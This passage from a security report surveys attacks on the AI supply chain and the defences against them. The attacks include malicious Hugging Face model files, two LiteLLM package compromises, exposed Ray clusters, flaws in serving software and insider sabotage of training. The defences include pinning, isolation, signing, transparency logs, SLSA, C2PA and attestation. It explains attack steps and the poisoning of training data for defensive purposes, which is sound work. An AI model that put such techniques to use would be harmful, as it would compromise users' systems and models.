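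The code first ran fourteen seconds after the upload, on the agent's own machine. It published the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list, which is how JFrog learned so much about the agent. The task list showed that the agent was also running a phishing server.

Five hours later the same account, under a new name, uploaded a supposed Mistral model with no weights. It contained only a configuration file and Python code, so scanners had no pickles to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The code searched for storage folders and databases typical of a service that runs models for customers, so the attacker may have been targeting a particular company. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. The folders for stolen data were empty, and JFrog knows of no victim apart from the agent.

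### Which defences would have helped

Users can combine several defences, most of which take little effort. The table applies four of them to the cases above. In the last column, the user opens the file on a machine that holds no passwords and can't reach the internet or other internal systems.

| Case | Weights in safetensors | Refusing custom code | Pinning a version | Isolated loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
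| Hugging Face intrusion | No | No, the code was in a Jinja expression | No | Yes, for the most part |
| Diffusers, None.py | No | Not before version 0.38.0 | Only if the file appeared after the pinned version | Yes, for the most part |
| Diffusers, timing | No | Not before version 0.38.0 | Yes | Yes, for the most part |
| Fake Privacy Filter | No | No, users ran the script themselves | No | Yes, the script had to download the malware |
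| Fake Llama model | Only against the pickles | Only against the Python files | No | Yes, for the most part |
| Fake Mistral model | No | Yes | No | Yes, for the most part |

Safetensors works as intended, but attackers now have other places to put their code. PyTorch's newer default has the same limitation. It would have blocked the two pickles in the fake Llama model but not its Python files. Transformers renders chat templates in a sandbox, which would have stopped that model's template, but ThreatRoundup warns that some servers render templates without a sandbox.

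File scanners read a pickle's instructions without carrying them out and flag calls to functions on a list of dangerous ones. An attacker can evade them by using a harmful function that isn't on the list or, as with the fake Mistral model, by leaving out the pickle. Scanners also raise false alarms, since harmless models sometimes call unusual functions. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of the models on Hugging Face would produce more than 30,000 warnings, and users would soon learn to ignore them. JFrog, which sells a scanner, calls the false-alarm rate of existing scanners "staggering" and says its own reduces false alarms by 96%. Scanners do catch crude attacks. In an earlier search for known exploits, JFrog flagged about 100 models on Hugging Face, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*.

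Refusing custom code is still a sensible default because it stops the simplest attacks, including the fake Mistral model. But the refusal is only as reliable as the library that enforces it, so users also need to install updates. Some models don't run without their custom code, and anyone who needs one has to read the code first. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the maintainers' advice for users who couldn't update Diffusers immediately included searching a downloaded model's folders for unexpected Python files.

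Pinning makes the library load one exact version of a repository, identified by a hash, instead of the latest. It protects against an attacker who later takes over a good repository, and against the timing attack on Diffusers. Like any hash check, it doesn't help if the file was malicious from the start, and it doesn't cover anything the code downloads while running. The creator of the fake Privacy Filter could change the malware at any time by editing the text on the outside site, and every file in the repository would still have matched its hash.

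Isolation is the most general of these defences because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack, but it has to be strict. Hugging Face's workers already ran in containers, which separate programs from one another, but those containers held production credentials and could reach the rest of the cluster. The agents would have gained much less from reading a worker's settings if those settings had held no secrets. Malicious code can still run inside an isolated machine, and an attacker might escape by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the isolation software.

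A server that has to download models can't be cut off from the internet completely. Limiting its connections to Hugging Face isn't enough, because the July agents and the ARTEX agent both sent stolen data there. ThreatRoundup suggests letting such servers download from the site but not upload to it. That would have stopped the fake Llama and Mistral models from sending out the data they collected.

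Monitoring helps when these measures fail. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig says that unusual behaviour inside the infrastructure, not perimeter defences, revealed the July intrusion. A worker that reads datasets has a narrow job, so it should be easy to notice when one starts a command shell or requests cloud credentials. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, reports that its existing rules cover most of the behaviour in that attack. But an alert only limits the damage if someone acts on it quickly, and these agents took less than 13 hours to move from one worker to several clusters.

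## Compromised libraries, training clusters and serving software

Someone who loads only safe model files still has to trust the software that loads them. A typical pipeline relies on hundreds of libraries, a system that spreads work across many machines, and a server that answers users' requests. An attacker who controls any of these can attack the pipeline without a malicious model file.

Training clusters are attractive targets because they are expensive. Data-centre graphics processors can cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so research teams usually share them, and each team needs permission to run its own code. Because unfamiliar code is routine on a training cluster, an intruder is harder to notice there than on most company servers, where such code is a warning sign. Many of the tools that coordinate clusters are also designed for trusted networks and accept commands from any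 machine that can reach them.

Another weak point is the gateway, a program that passes requests from a company's applications to models from many providers. It may hold the company's keys for all of them. STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) explains that LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, handles authentication, routing and billing in one place. The hacking contest Pwn2Own made it an official target in 2026. That year, LiteLLM's developers fixed several flaws in the gateway itself, including one that let attackers insert database commands into the step that checks users' keys.

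Most Python programmers install libraries from PyPI, the Python Package Index, and each library can install others, forming long dependency chains. In March 2026, 2,337 PyPI packages listed LiteLLM as a direct dependency, according to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, so many people had installed it without choosing to.

### Two earlier compromises

In December 2022 an attacker got malware into installations of PyTorch's nightly builds, the test versions released every day. The builds needed a package called torchtriton, which the project kept on its own server. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and the installer downloaded PyPI's copy instead. For five days, Linux users who installed a nightly build also got a program that stole environment variables and files, including SSH keys. The stable releases were unaffected.

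Two years later an attacker put a cryptocurrency miner into versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 of Ultralytics, a library for recognising objects in pictures. The company removed both, but users soon reported that 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 were also malicious, according to TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware*. The attacker had got in through the project's automated build system, and published the second pair with an old PyPI key that nobody had revoked.

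### LiteLLM, March 2026

The attack on LiteLLM started with Trivy, an open-source tool that scans software for known security flaws. LiteLLM ran Trivy as part of its automated build. On 19 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish a poisoned version of Trivy, according to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026).

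In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three weaknesses in that build. It installed Trivy without fixing the version, ran all its steps in one environment, and kept permanent credentials for publishing releases there. Trivy, a scanner that only needed to read the code, could therefore also read those credentials. In *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, Boost Security counted over 230 secrets that the scanning job could reach, including cloud keys, database addresses and keys for dozens of model providers.

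LiteLLM and PyPI both trace the theft to Trivy, but the exact route is uncertain. The build logs that Boost Security sampled from 19 to 24 March all showed a clean version of the scanner. Boost Security thinks that, if Trivy was the source, a developer's machine or another build job probably downloaded the poisoned program from somewhere else.

On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. They bypassed the project's release process, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that no malicious code entered the main source code on GitHub. Reviewing that source alone would therefore not have revealed the attack, but comparing the packages with it would have, as would noticing that GitHub had no release with either number.

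In version 1.82.7 the malware ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. In version 1.82.8 the attackers used a file ending in .pth, a type of file from which Python can run code every time it starts. The malware would then run whenever someone used Python on a machine with 1.82.8 installed, even for something unrelated to LiteLLM.

The malware gathered SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, encrypted them, and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, a domain the attackers chose to look official. On a machine in a Kubernetes cluster, it also tried to read all the cluster's secrets and install a back door on every machine, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

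The malware was discovered because of a bug. It began by starting another copy of Python, which read the same .pth file and started another copy, and so on until the machine ran out of resources. At 10:58, six minutes after the upload, a plugin in the code editor Cursor installed version 1.82.8 on a FutureSearch engineer's laptop, which froze. FutureSearch's *I'm the engineer who got PyPI to quarantine litellm* (2026) describes how the engineer, who had no training in security research, traced the cause with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

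Without the bug, the attack could easily have taken longer to find, but Trend Micro (2026) probably goes too far in concluding that nobody would have noticed it. TeamPCP had announced another large supply-chain attack in its Telegram channel that morning, and at least one researcher was watching.

The attackers also tried to suppress a warning that a researcher had posted on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48. An hour later they closed it from the chief executive's account, and a network of apparently hijacked accounts buried it under messages such as "Thanks, that helped!" Boost Security classed 293 of the page's 334 comments as spam. The attackers then made 70 of the company's private repositories public in just over three minutes.

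### How many downloads, and how many victims

FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives over 119,000. The counts differ mainly because they cover different lengths of time. The download rates are similar, at roughly 1,000 a minute in FutureSearch's count and 780 in PyPI's. FutureSearch assumed that PyPI had blocked the packages after 46 minutes, and LiteLLM also says "about 40 minutes". PyPI says that the packages were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, and that it received the first report only after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI's figure is better because PyPI has the records of its own actions and could hardly have blocked the packages before anyone reported them.

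Neither number is a count of victims, because an automated system can download the same package many times and a single download can end up on many machines. Trend Micro's figure of over 95 million covers a month of ordinary LiteLLM downloads, nearly all of them harmless.

In August the security company Hudson Rock obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack. It contained 433,909 files, and Hudson Rock linked 118,829 of them to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* reports 434,000 exposed build pipelines, but that figure seems to be the number of files. CloudSEK, which also studied the data, put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500 and stressed that exposure did not mean a confirmed breach. An organisation could have replaced its stolen keys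 before anyone used them.

The best-known confirmed victim is Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It told Fortune it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion gang Lapsus$ published samples of Mercor's data and said it had taken up to four terabytes. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports a claim of only hundreds of gigabytes. Mercor didn't answer questions about either claim.

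Meta paused its work with Mercor, which faced at least seven class-action lawsuits by 23 April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the intruders may also have learned how customers train their models. These reports all concern stolen data. An intruder at a data supplier might also be able to poison examples before delivery, but nobody has reported that in this breach.

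In August, Australian police charged two men they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP. Police estimate the group's whole campaign at over 1,000 affected organisations and 500,000 stolen credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026). The campaign allegedly also hit the French AI company Mistral, whose official Python package had a malicious release in May.

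### LiteLLM again, October 2026

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March. Its build system began obtaining short-lived publishing credentials and signing the container images (ready-to-run copies of the software). According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, only an account tied to one laptop in the office could approve a release. An attacker still got past these controls seven months later.

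*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the compromise to 27 May, when somebody published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool. LiteLLM quickly removed the file and decided to revoke the key, but never did. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of the company's account. The attacker then used that token to run jobs that collected more secrets, including two engineers' tokens.

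The attacker first tried to change the release system through an ordinary proposal, which nobody approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the approval rule and pointed the release system at a copy of the source code under the name Berri-AI, which differs from the real BerriAI only by a hyphen. LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule that week to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

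LiteLLM's own release system then built, signed and published the malware as version 1.107.0, so checking the signature would not have revealed the tampering.

The package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October, and the infected container images stayed up about an hour longer, according to *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Help Net Security, 2026). The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon cloud keys. Criminals use such access to run models at the victim's expense. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

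In both attacks, the known malware stole credentials and let the attackers run further commands, but it didn't alter any models. An attacker who controls a gateway could still change a model's answers without altering its weights, because questions and answers pass through the gateway.

### Ray clusters open to the internet

Ray, an open-source system from Anyscale, divides computing jobs among a cluster of machines. For years, it ran the programs users sent it without requiring a password. Researchers reported this as a critical flaw in 2023, but Anyscale disputed the label because running submitted code is Ray's purpose, and its documentation told users to keep clusters on a trusted network. As a result, there was no patch to install, and many security scanners didn't flag the problem.

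Many users had connected their clusters to the internet regardless. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been taking over exposed Ray clusters for at least seven months, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters but didn't name their owners. The attackers mined cryptocurrency and could read whatever secrets the clusters held, such as database passwords and keys for OpenAI, Hugging Face and Slack accounts.

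Oligo described a larger campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, in November 2025. The attackers used Ray's own scheduling features to spread their miner through each cluster, and used infected clusters to attack others. They limited the miner to about 60% of a machine's processing power to attract less attention. By then more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand during the first campaign, though that figure counts all exposed servers, whether or not they were infected. Ray added optional authentication with a secret token the same month.

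These attackers could do anything on a cluster that the people training models on it could. They could have copied weights, changed datasets or edited a checkpoint during training. The published evidence shows cryptocurrency mining and theft, but nobody seems to have documented an altered model. Mining pays immediately, whereas a backdoor is worth something only if the attacker knows who will use the model. Still, an owner who finds a miner on a training cluster can't assume the intruder left the models alone, and has to compare the files with copies the intruder couldn't reach.

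### Flaws in serving software

A correctly configured server can still have flaws in its code. In August 2025 Wiz published an attack that combined three flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's software for serving models. An oversized request produced an error message containing the name of a block of memory that Triton used for internal messages. Triton also let users pass large inputs by naming a block of shared memory, and it didn't check whether the block was one of its own. An attacker could therefore submit the name from the error message, read and rewrite the internal messages, and eventually run any code on the server.

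This needed no password. Wiz warned that an attacker could steal the models, read users' data or manipulate the models' answers. NVIDIA released a fix on the day of the disclosure, when there were no reports of real attacks.

vLLM, a widely used inference engine, has had flaws that come from pickle's ability to run code. When a model is too large for one machine, the machines running it have to exchange data. Oligo found in November 2025 that several serving programs did this with a function that unpickles whatever arrives over the network. It had reported the same mistake in Meta's Llama software a year earlier, and then found it in vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. Developers had copied code from one project to another, and one SGLang file even had a comment saying that it was adapted from vLLM.

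This vLLM flaw affected an older engine when it ran across several machines, so most single-machine users were safe. The dangerous pickled data came from the network rather than the model file, so storing the weights in safetensors would not have protected multi-machine users.

### Sabotage from inside: ByteDance

An insider can sabotage training without exploiting a software flaw or using a stolen key. In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with a research team's training jobs and that it had dismissed him in August. Posts on Chinese social media had claimed that the sabotage affected over 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those numbers seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial products and large language models were unaffected.

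In November ByteDance sued him in a Beijing court, alleging that he had tampered with code to disrupt the training. It sought 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. No judgment seems to be public, so the account comes from ByteDance's statements and the size of the loss remains unproven. Anonymous posts had also claimed that he changed random settings in other people's experiments and stopped their jobs, but the company didn't confirm this.

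The case shows a motive other than profit, and it shows that sabotage of this kind can look like bad luck. Training runs often fail by accident, as one of the Apertus team's did, and a researcher who gets poor results will usually suspect the idea or the code before suspecting a colleague.

### Which defence would have stopped which step

The table matches each defence to a step in these incidents. The last column lists what an attacker could still do.

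| Defence | Step it would have stopped | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing each dependency to a version and hash | Automatic installation of the bad PyTorch, Ultralytics and LiteLLM releases | The owner can approve a bad version when updating |
| Waiting a few days before installing new releases | Installation of either LiteLLM attack | Malware that stays hidden for longer |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Uploading LiteLLM's March releases with a stolen key | Taking over the build system, as in October |
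| Isolating build steps | A scanner reading the publishing keys | Theft of whatever the scanner itself needs |
| Authentication | Strangers submitting jobs to Ray | Logging in with stolen credentials |
| Limiting outgoing traffic | Sending stolen passwords to an unfamiliar domain | Sending them to a permitted site |
| Separation of duties | One person changing a shared training job or release alone | One attacker using two people's tokens |
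| Monitoring | Weeks of mining on a cluster | Damage done before anyone responds |

Pinning dependencies to exact versions takes little effort, and it protected users of LiteLLM's official container image in March. But 88% of the packages that depended directly on LiteLLM would have accepted the malicious releases, and PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took the latest version. Pinning a version without a hash gives weaker protection, because someone with a stolen key could add a new malicious file to an old release. In July 2026, PyPI closed most of that gap by refusing new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a description quoted by Willison. PyPI knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the gap.

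Waiting before installing a new release also takes little effort. PyPI suggests three days, and both LiteLLM attacks were over in less than three hours. Security companies scan new packages without relying on ordinary users, so malware could still be found if everyone waited, although the March attack was discovered because an ordinary user's laptop froze. Waiting also delays fixes for known flaws, so updates that contain them need an exception.

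FutureSearch argued after the March attack that Trusted Publishing, PyPI's system of short-lived credentials, would have prevented it. PyPI issues these credentials only to a named build system and they expire soon afterwards, so a key stolen on 19 March would have been useless on 24 March. LiteLLM adopted the system, and in October the attacker made the approved build system do the publishing. Trusted Publishing had worked as intended, but the attack had shifted to the GitHub accounts that controlled the build.

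Separation of duties failed in October because one attacker held both of the tokens used to give the two approvals. Approval from a physical device is much harder to steal, and LiteLLM had required it until a few days earlier, but Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have removed that requirement. The rule holds only if no single account can switch it off. The equivalent in a training cluster is to let researchers submit their own jobs but not edit the shared code, datasets or checkpoints that their colleagues' jobs depend on.

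Limits on outgoing traffic would have blocked the known theft in March, because no legitimate installation needed to contact models.litellm.cloud. They work less well against an attacker who sends data through a service the machine has to reach, as the agents did in the Hugging Face intrusion. Model servers are easier to restrict than developers' laptops because they normally have to contact only a few known addresses.

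## Signatures, provenance records and what regulators ask for

Many of these attacks succeeded because the victim couldn't tell who had made a file or whether someone had changed it since. With a digital signature, users can check both for a single file. But a model is usually a folder of many files, so publishers need a way to sign the folder as a whole. Users also need a way to check that the signing key belongs to the publisher.

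### Signing a model and checking the signature

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common format for model signatures. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that it works with any kind of model file and with several kinds of key. Its default partner is Sigstore, a public signing service that spares publishers from having to guard a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the two fit together:

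1. The publisher's tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights and the configuration.
2. It lists these hashes in one file, called a manifest.
3. The publisher logs in to an account that Sigstore recognises, or the training system identifies itself automatically. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a newly made key to that identity and expires after about ten minutes.
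4. The tool signs the manifest with the key and then throws the key away.
5. Sigstore enters the signature and certificate in a public log. The publisher uploads both with the model, together with proof that the log contains them.
6. Before loading the model, the user's tool recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature, the log entry and the name on the certificate.

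The user has to tell the tool which signer's name to expect. Anyone with a suitable account can sign through Sigstore, so the creator of the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it under their own account, and a tool that accepted any valid signature would have accepted it.

Because the signature covers the whole manifest, changing one line of a chat template in the folder makes the check fail, even if the weights are untouched. The signature is in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage their models.

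Adoption of model signing has been slow. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) also lists Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, among the hubs that have integrated model signing, but describes the Kaggle work as an experiment and a prototype. In early 2026, Chainguard's *The maturity gap in ML pipeline infrastructure* (2026) found that only a few platforms had signed models and that the common tools for building pipelines did not encourage signing. Chainguard sells secured software, so it benefits from pointing out such gaps, but Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) described the public repositories similarly that April.

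### Proving that one file belongs to a large set

A flat list of hashes is fine for a model with a few dozen files, but it is clumsy for a log or dataset with millions of entries, because checking one entry requires the whole list. A Merkle tree solves this by combining the hashes in pairs until only one is left.

Suppose eight files have hashes h1 to h8, and H(a, b) is the hash of a and b joined together. The first round hashes neighbouring pairs to give h12 = H(h1, h2), h34, h56 and h78. The second gives h1234 = H(h12, h34) and h5678. The third gives the root, H(h1234, h5678), which depends on every bit of all eight files.

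Suppose a user has the root from a trusted source and wants to check that file 3 belongs to the set. The user needs only three other hashes, h4, h12 and h5678, and computes

h3 from the file itself,
h34 = H(h3, h4),
h1234 = H(h12, h34),
root = H(h1234, h5678).

If the result matches the trusted root, file 3 is the original. An attacker with a different file would have to find three hashes that lead to the same root, which is infeasible with a sound hash function. The three hashes can come from anyone, including the attacker, since wrong ones only make the check fail.

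Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 records, so a proof for one record among a million takes about twenty hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes, compared with 32 megabytes for the full list of hashes.

### How outsiders can audit a log

A transparency log, such as the one Sigstore runs, is a Merkle tree that only grows. The operator adds each new signature as an entry and regularly publishes a signed statement of the current root and the number of entries. A dishonest operator could still try to rewrite an old entry, or show different logs to different people.

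Outsiders can detect a rewritten entry if someone has kept an earlier root. Suppose the log had four entries yesterday and has eight today. A user who saved yesterday's root, h1234, asks the operator to show that today's log begins with the same four entries. The operator sends h5678, and the user checks that H(h1234, h5678) equals today's root. If the operator had changed entry 2 overnight, this check would fail, and the operator couldn't find another value to send in place of h5678 that would make it pass.

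Showing two versions of the log is harder to detect, because each version can be consistent with its own past. An operator working with an attacker could show the victim a log that contains a forged signature from a well-known company, and show the company a log without it. The victim and the company can discover this by comparing the roots they received for the same number of entries. If the roots differ and both carry the operator's signature, they prove that the operator cheated. Few users would compare roots with strangers, so some logs rely on independent witnesses. A witness checks that each new root extends the last one it saw, then adds its own signature. Users reject roots that too few witnesses have signed.

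None of this stops anyone from putting a bad signature in the log. The log makes bad signatures visible, but a company has to watch it for signatures in the company's name that the company didn't make. Sigstore's announcement gives the example of a rogue insider who signs a model as if the company had released it.

### Recording how a file was made

A signature identifies who approved a file but not how the file was made. For software, that information usually comes from a build attestation, a signed statement of which system built a package, from which source code and with which instructions. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of industry guidelines, grades these attestations by how hard they are to fake. Build Level 1 requires only that an attestation exist, and SLSA's *Build* track describes it as "trivial to bypass or forge". At Level 2, a hosted build service signs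 the attestation, which guards against tampering after the build. Level 3 also guards against tampering during the build by requiring the service to keep builds separate from one another and from its signing credentials.

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of popular JavaScript tools. The attack then spread to other packages, including some from Mistral. According to the SLSA project (2026), the attackers first proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automatic check ran the proposed code with TanStack's own permissions, and the code planted poisoned files in a cache that TanStack's release job also used. When that job next ran, the planted code read the job's identity token from memory and used it to publish the packages.

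The malicious packages had valid attestations that named the right repository, release job and branch. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) quoted researchers who called them Level 3 attestations. The SLSA project replied that the standard attestations on npm, the main index of JavaScript packages, only reach Level 2, and that a real Level 3 service would have blocked the shared cache. SLSA has an interest in defending its top level, but its published rules do forbid both the poisoned cache and the exposed token. A simple alert for packages published by a failed job would also have worked, because both jobs that published malicious packages ended in failure, but nobody had set one up.

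Another tool, in-toto, covers the whole chain of steps. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps, who may perform each one, and which earlier outputs each must use as inputs. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the hashes of its inputs and outputs. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, applies this to the 2024 backdoor in xz, a compression program, where a maintainer added malicious files while packaging a release. The packaged files didn't match the public source, so the release would have failed a check that required them to match. In a machine-learning pipeline, a similar rule could require the training job to read exactly the files that the filtering job wrote, so an intruder couldn't add documents between the two steps unnoticed.

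Software users can have an independent party rebuild a package from source and compare the results. NCSC-NZ suggests that model developers similarly release the components and instructions so that users can build the model themselves and compare checksums. That could work for a small classifier, but few users could afford to retrain a large language model. Graphics processors can also add numbers in a different order between runs, which changes the rounding and therefore the hash. Users of large models mostly have to trust the developer's record of the training run.

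### Bills of materials and C2PA manifests

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For software, it names the libraries and their versions. For an AI system, it can also name the base model, the training data, the licences and the known limitations. When someone discovers that a library or dataset is malicious, an organisation with good bills of materials can quickly find out which of its systems use it.

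Automated systems can also act on a model's bill of materials. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, describes a cluster that read this list before running a model and rejected the model because of its licence, although its signature was valid.

But the supplier writes the list and can leave things out. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, released in April 2026, offers a partial check by comparing the weights of two models. One of its tests examines how the vectors that represent tokens are positioned relative to one another, a pattern that survives fine-tuning. The kit can therefore expose a supplier who claims to have trained a model from scratch but actually altered somebody else's. It can't identify the data the supplier used.

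C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is best known for attaching signed records of origin, called manifests, to photographs and videos. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the standard to datasets and models. A dataset's manifest lists the address and hash of each file, and can list the training, test and evaluation parts separately. Images can have their own manifests embedded in the file, but text and binary files need a separate one.

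The guidance treats whatever went into a file as its ingredients. A fine-tuned model's ingredients are the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, and a checkpoint's are the previous checkpoint and the data used since. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a developer can follow these links to the last checkpoint from before the model was trained on it and retrain from there. This only works if the developer recorded the checkpoints during training.

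C2PA overstates the protection when it describes a model trained on protected data and software as ready to make "secure predictions". A manifest can show that the training data matches what the signer listed, but if the signer downloaded poisoned images, the manifest will include their hashes and those images will match too.

### Hardware that reports what it ran

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't normally read. As the program starts, the chip computes a hash of it, known as a measurement, and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built in. A remote user can check the signature to learn which program is running without trusting the machine's owner.

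Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a standard that the company OPAQUE released in September 2026, which uses this to control who can decrypt a model's weights. The protected program asks a key server for a challenge, which is a single-use random value. The processor, and the graphics processor if required, signs a statement containing the challenge, the measurement and a key for securing the reply. The server checks that the statement is fresh, that the certificates are genuine and unrevoked, and that the program is on the approved list. If these checks pass, it sends the decryption key in a form that only that program can open. The single-use challenge stops an attacker from replaying an old statement from an uncompromised machine.

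OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on protected AMD and Intel servers. Its public suite of 91 checks runs on invented evidence in an ordinary program and skips the graphics processor's signatures. Passing it therefore shows that the logic is right, but not that any machine is secure. Researchers have also extracted keys from such chips by physical attacks, and a statement signed with an extracted key looks the same as a real one.

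The same technique could prove that a particular training program ran on a particular dataset, if the program hashes the data it reads and the signed statement includes the hash. This would protect a customer against a cloud provider that swaps the data or code, but not against bad data the customer supplied.

| Record | What a successful check proves | Whom the user must still trust |
|---|---|---|
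| Model signature | The holder of a certain key or account approved exactly these files | The publisher, and whoever vouches for the publisher's identity |
| Transparency-log entry | The signature is in a log that others can inspect | People who watch the log and compare its roots |
| SLSA Build Level 2 | A named build service made the package from a named source | The service, the authors, and anyone who can interfere with a build |
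| SLSA Build Level 3 | The same, without interference from other builds | The service and the authors of the source |
| Signed bill of materials | The supplier stands behind this list | The supplier, to have listed everything truthfully |
| C2PA dataset manifest | The files match the ones the signer listed | The signer, to have trained on those files and checked their contents |
| Hardware attestation | A chip with a genuine key measured this program | The chip's maker, the program's authors, and whoever guards the machine |

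### How a harmful model can pass every check

An attacker who steals a signing key can sign anything until the owner revokes it. One remedy is to divide the power to sign among several keys. Nesbitt describes The Update Framework (TUF), a system for software repositories in which the only key that has to be online can only confirm that the list of files is up to date. Approving a new file takes a different key, which the owner can keep offline, and changing which keys are trusted takes several people with keys stored in different places. An intruder who takes over the server can't use it to add malware. The drawback is that someone has to fetch an offline key for each release, and LiteLLM's relaxed laptop rule shows how soon a team in a hurry may give up such precautions.

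Sigstore makes keys expire within minutes, which leaves little to steal. On 3 December 2026, Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* disclosed a flaw that undid this protection. Sigstore accepted a degenerate public key, for which one fixed 64-byte signature is valid for every message. An attacker with a single stolen identity token could get a certificate for that key and have a timestamp service confirm that the signature existed before the certificate expired. Since the signature was the same for every file, the attacker could attach it, with the old timestamp, to new files indefinitely. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day, including one for the Python library that the model-signing tool uses.

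An attacker can also gain a trusted identity without stealing it. npm lets a project name the GitHub repository that may publish its packages. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that some of those repositories no longer existed, and that anyone who claimed an abandoned name also gained the right to publish the project's packages. GitHub says it has shipped fixes.

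Sometimes an attacker signs malicious code, or a legitimate signer does so unknowingly. In August 2026 an intruder took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a caching library, and added malicious code to the main source. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* describes how the project's normal system then built and published the code with a valid attestation, and how the malware spread to more than 1,280 packages. Better isolation would have helped with TanStack but not here, because the source itself was malicious. Requiring a second person to approve each change might have helped, if the hijacked account couldn't switch that rule off. SLSA now has a separate track for recording whether such rules were in force.

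A volunteer may also honestly sign a compressed copy of a model without knowing that compression has activated a backdoor. NVIDIA's catalogue includes a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA published that copy, but it doesn't rule out that someone poisoned the training data years earlier at another company.

If an attacker poisons the data before the developer first records it, none of these records will reveal the attack. Suppose an attacker gets 250 poisoned documents into a web crawl. The developer hashes the crawl, lists it in a manifest, trains on it with attested software on attested hardware, and signs the model. Every check succeeds because nothing changed after the developer hashed the crawl.

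Finally, a signature protects only those who check it. A hub can check signatures for its users and display a badge, as the Kaggle prototype did, but then the users have to trust the hub. Users who check signatures themselves may still have to trust the service that supplies the model. NVIDIA tells users to download the certificate for checking its models from the NGC service, which also supplies the models and signatures. An attacker who controlled that service could replace all three, though a user who had saved the certificate earlier or got it elsewhere would notice.

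### Official guidance and the EU AI Act

Most official documents on these attacks are advisory. NIST's 2025 taxonomy mainly provides a shared vocabulary. For example, NCSC-NZ and its partners give NIST's code numbers next to each risk in their guidance on AI supply chains, so that organisations can look up the attack.

The 2025 guidance on AI data security from the NSA and its partners is more specific about signatures. It recommends hashing datasets, signing revisions, using signature methods that can withstand quantum computers, and keeping a signed, append-only record of where data came from and how it changed. It doesn't require organisations to keep that record on a blockchain.

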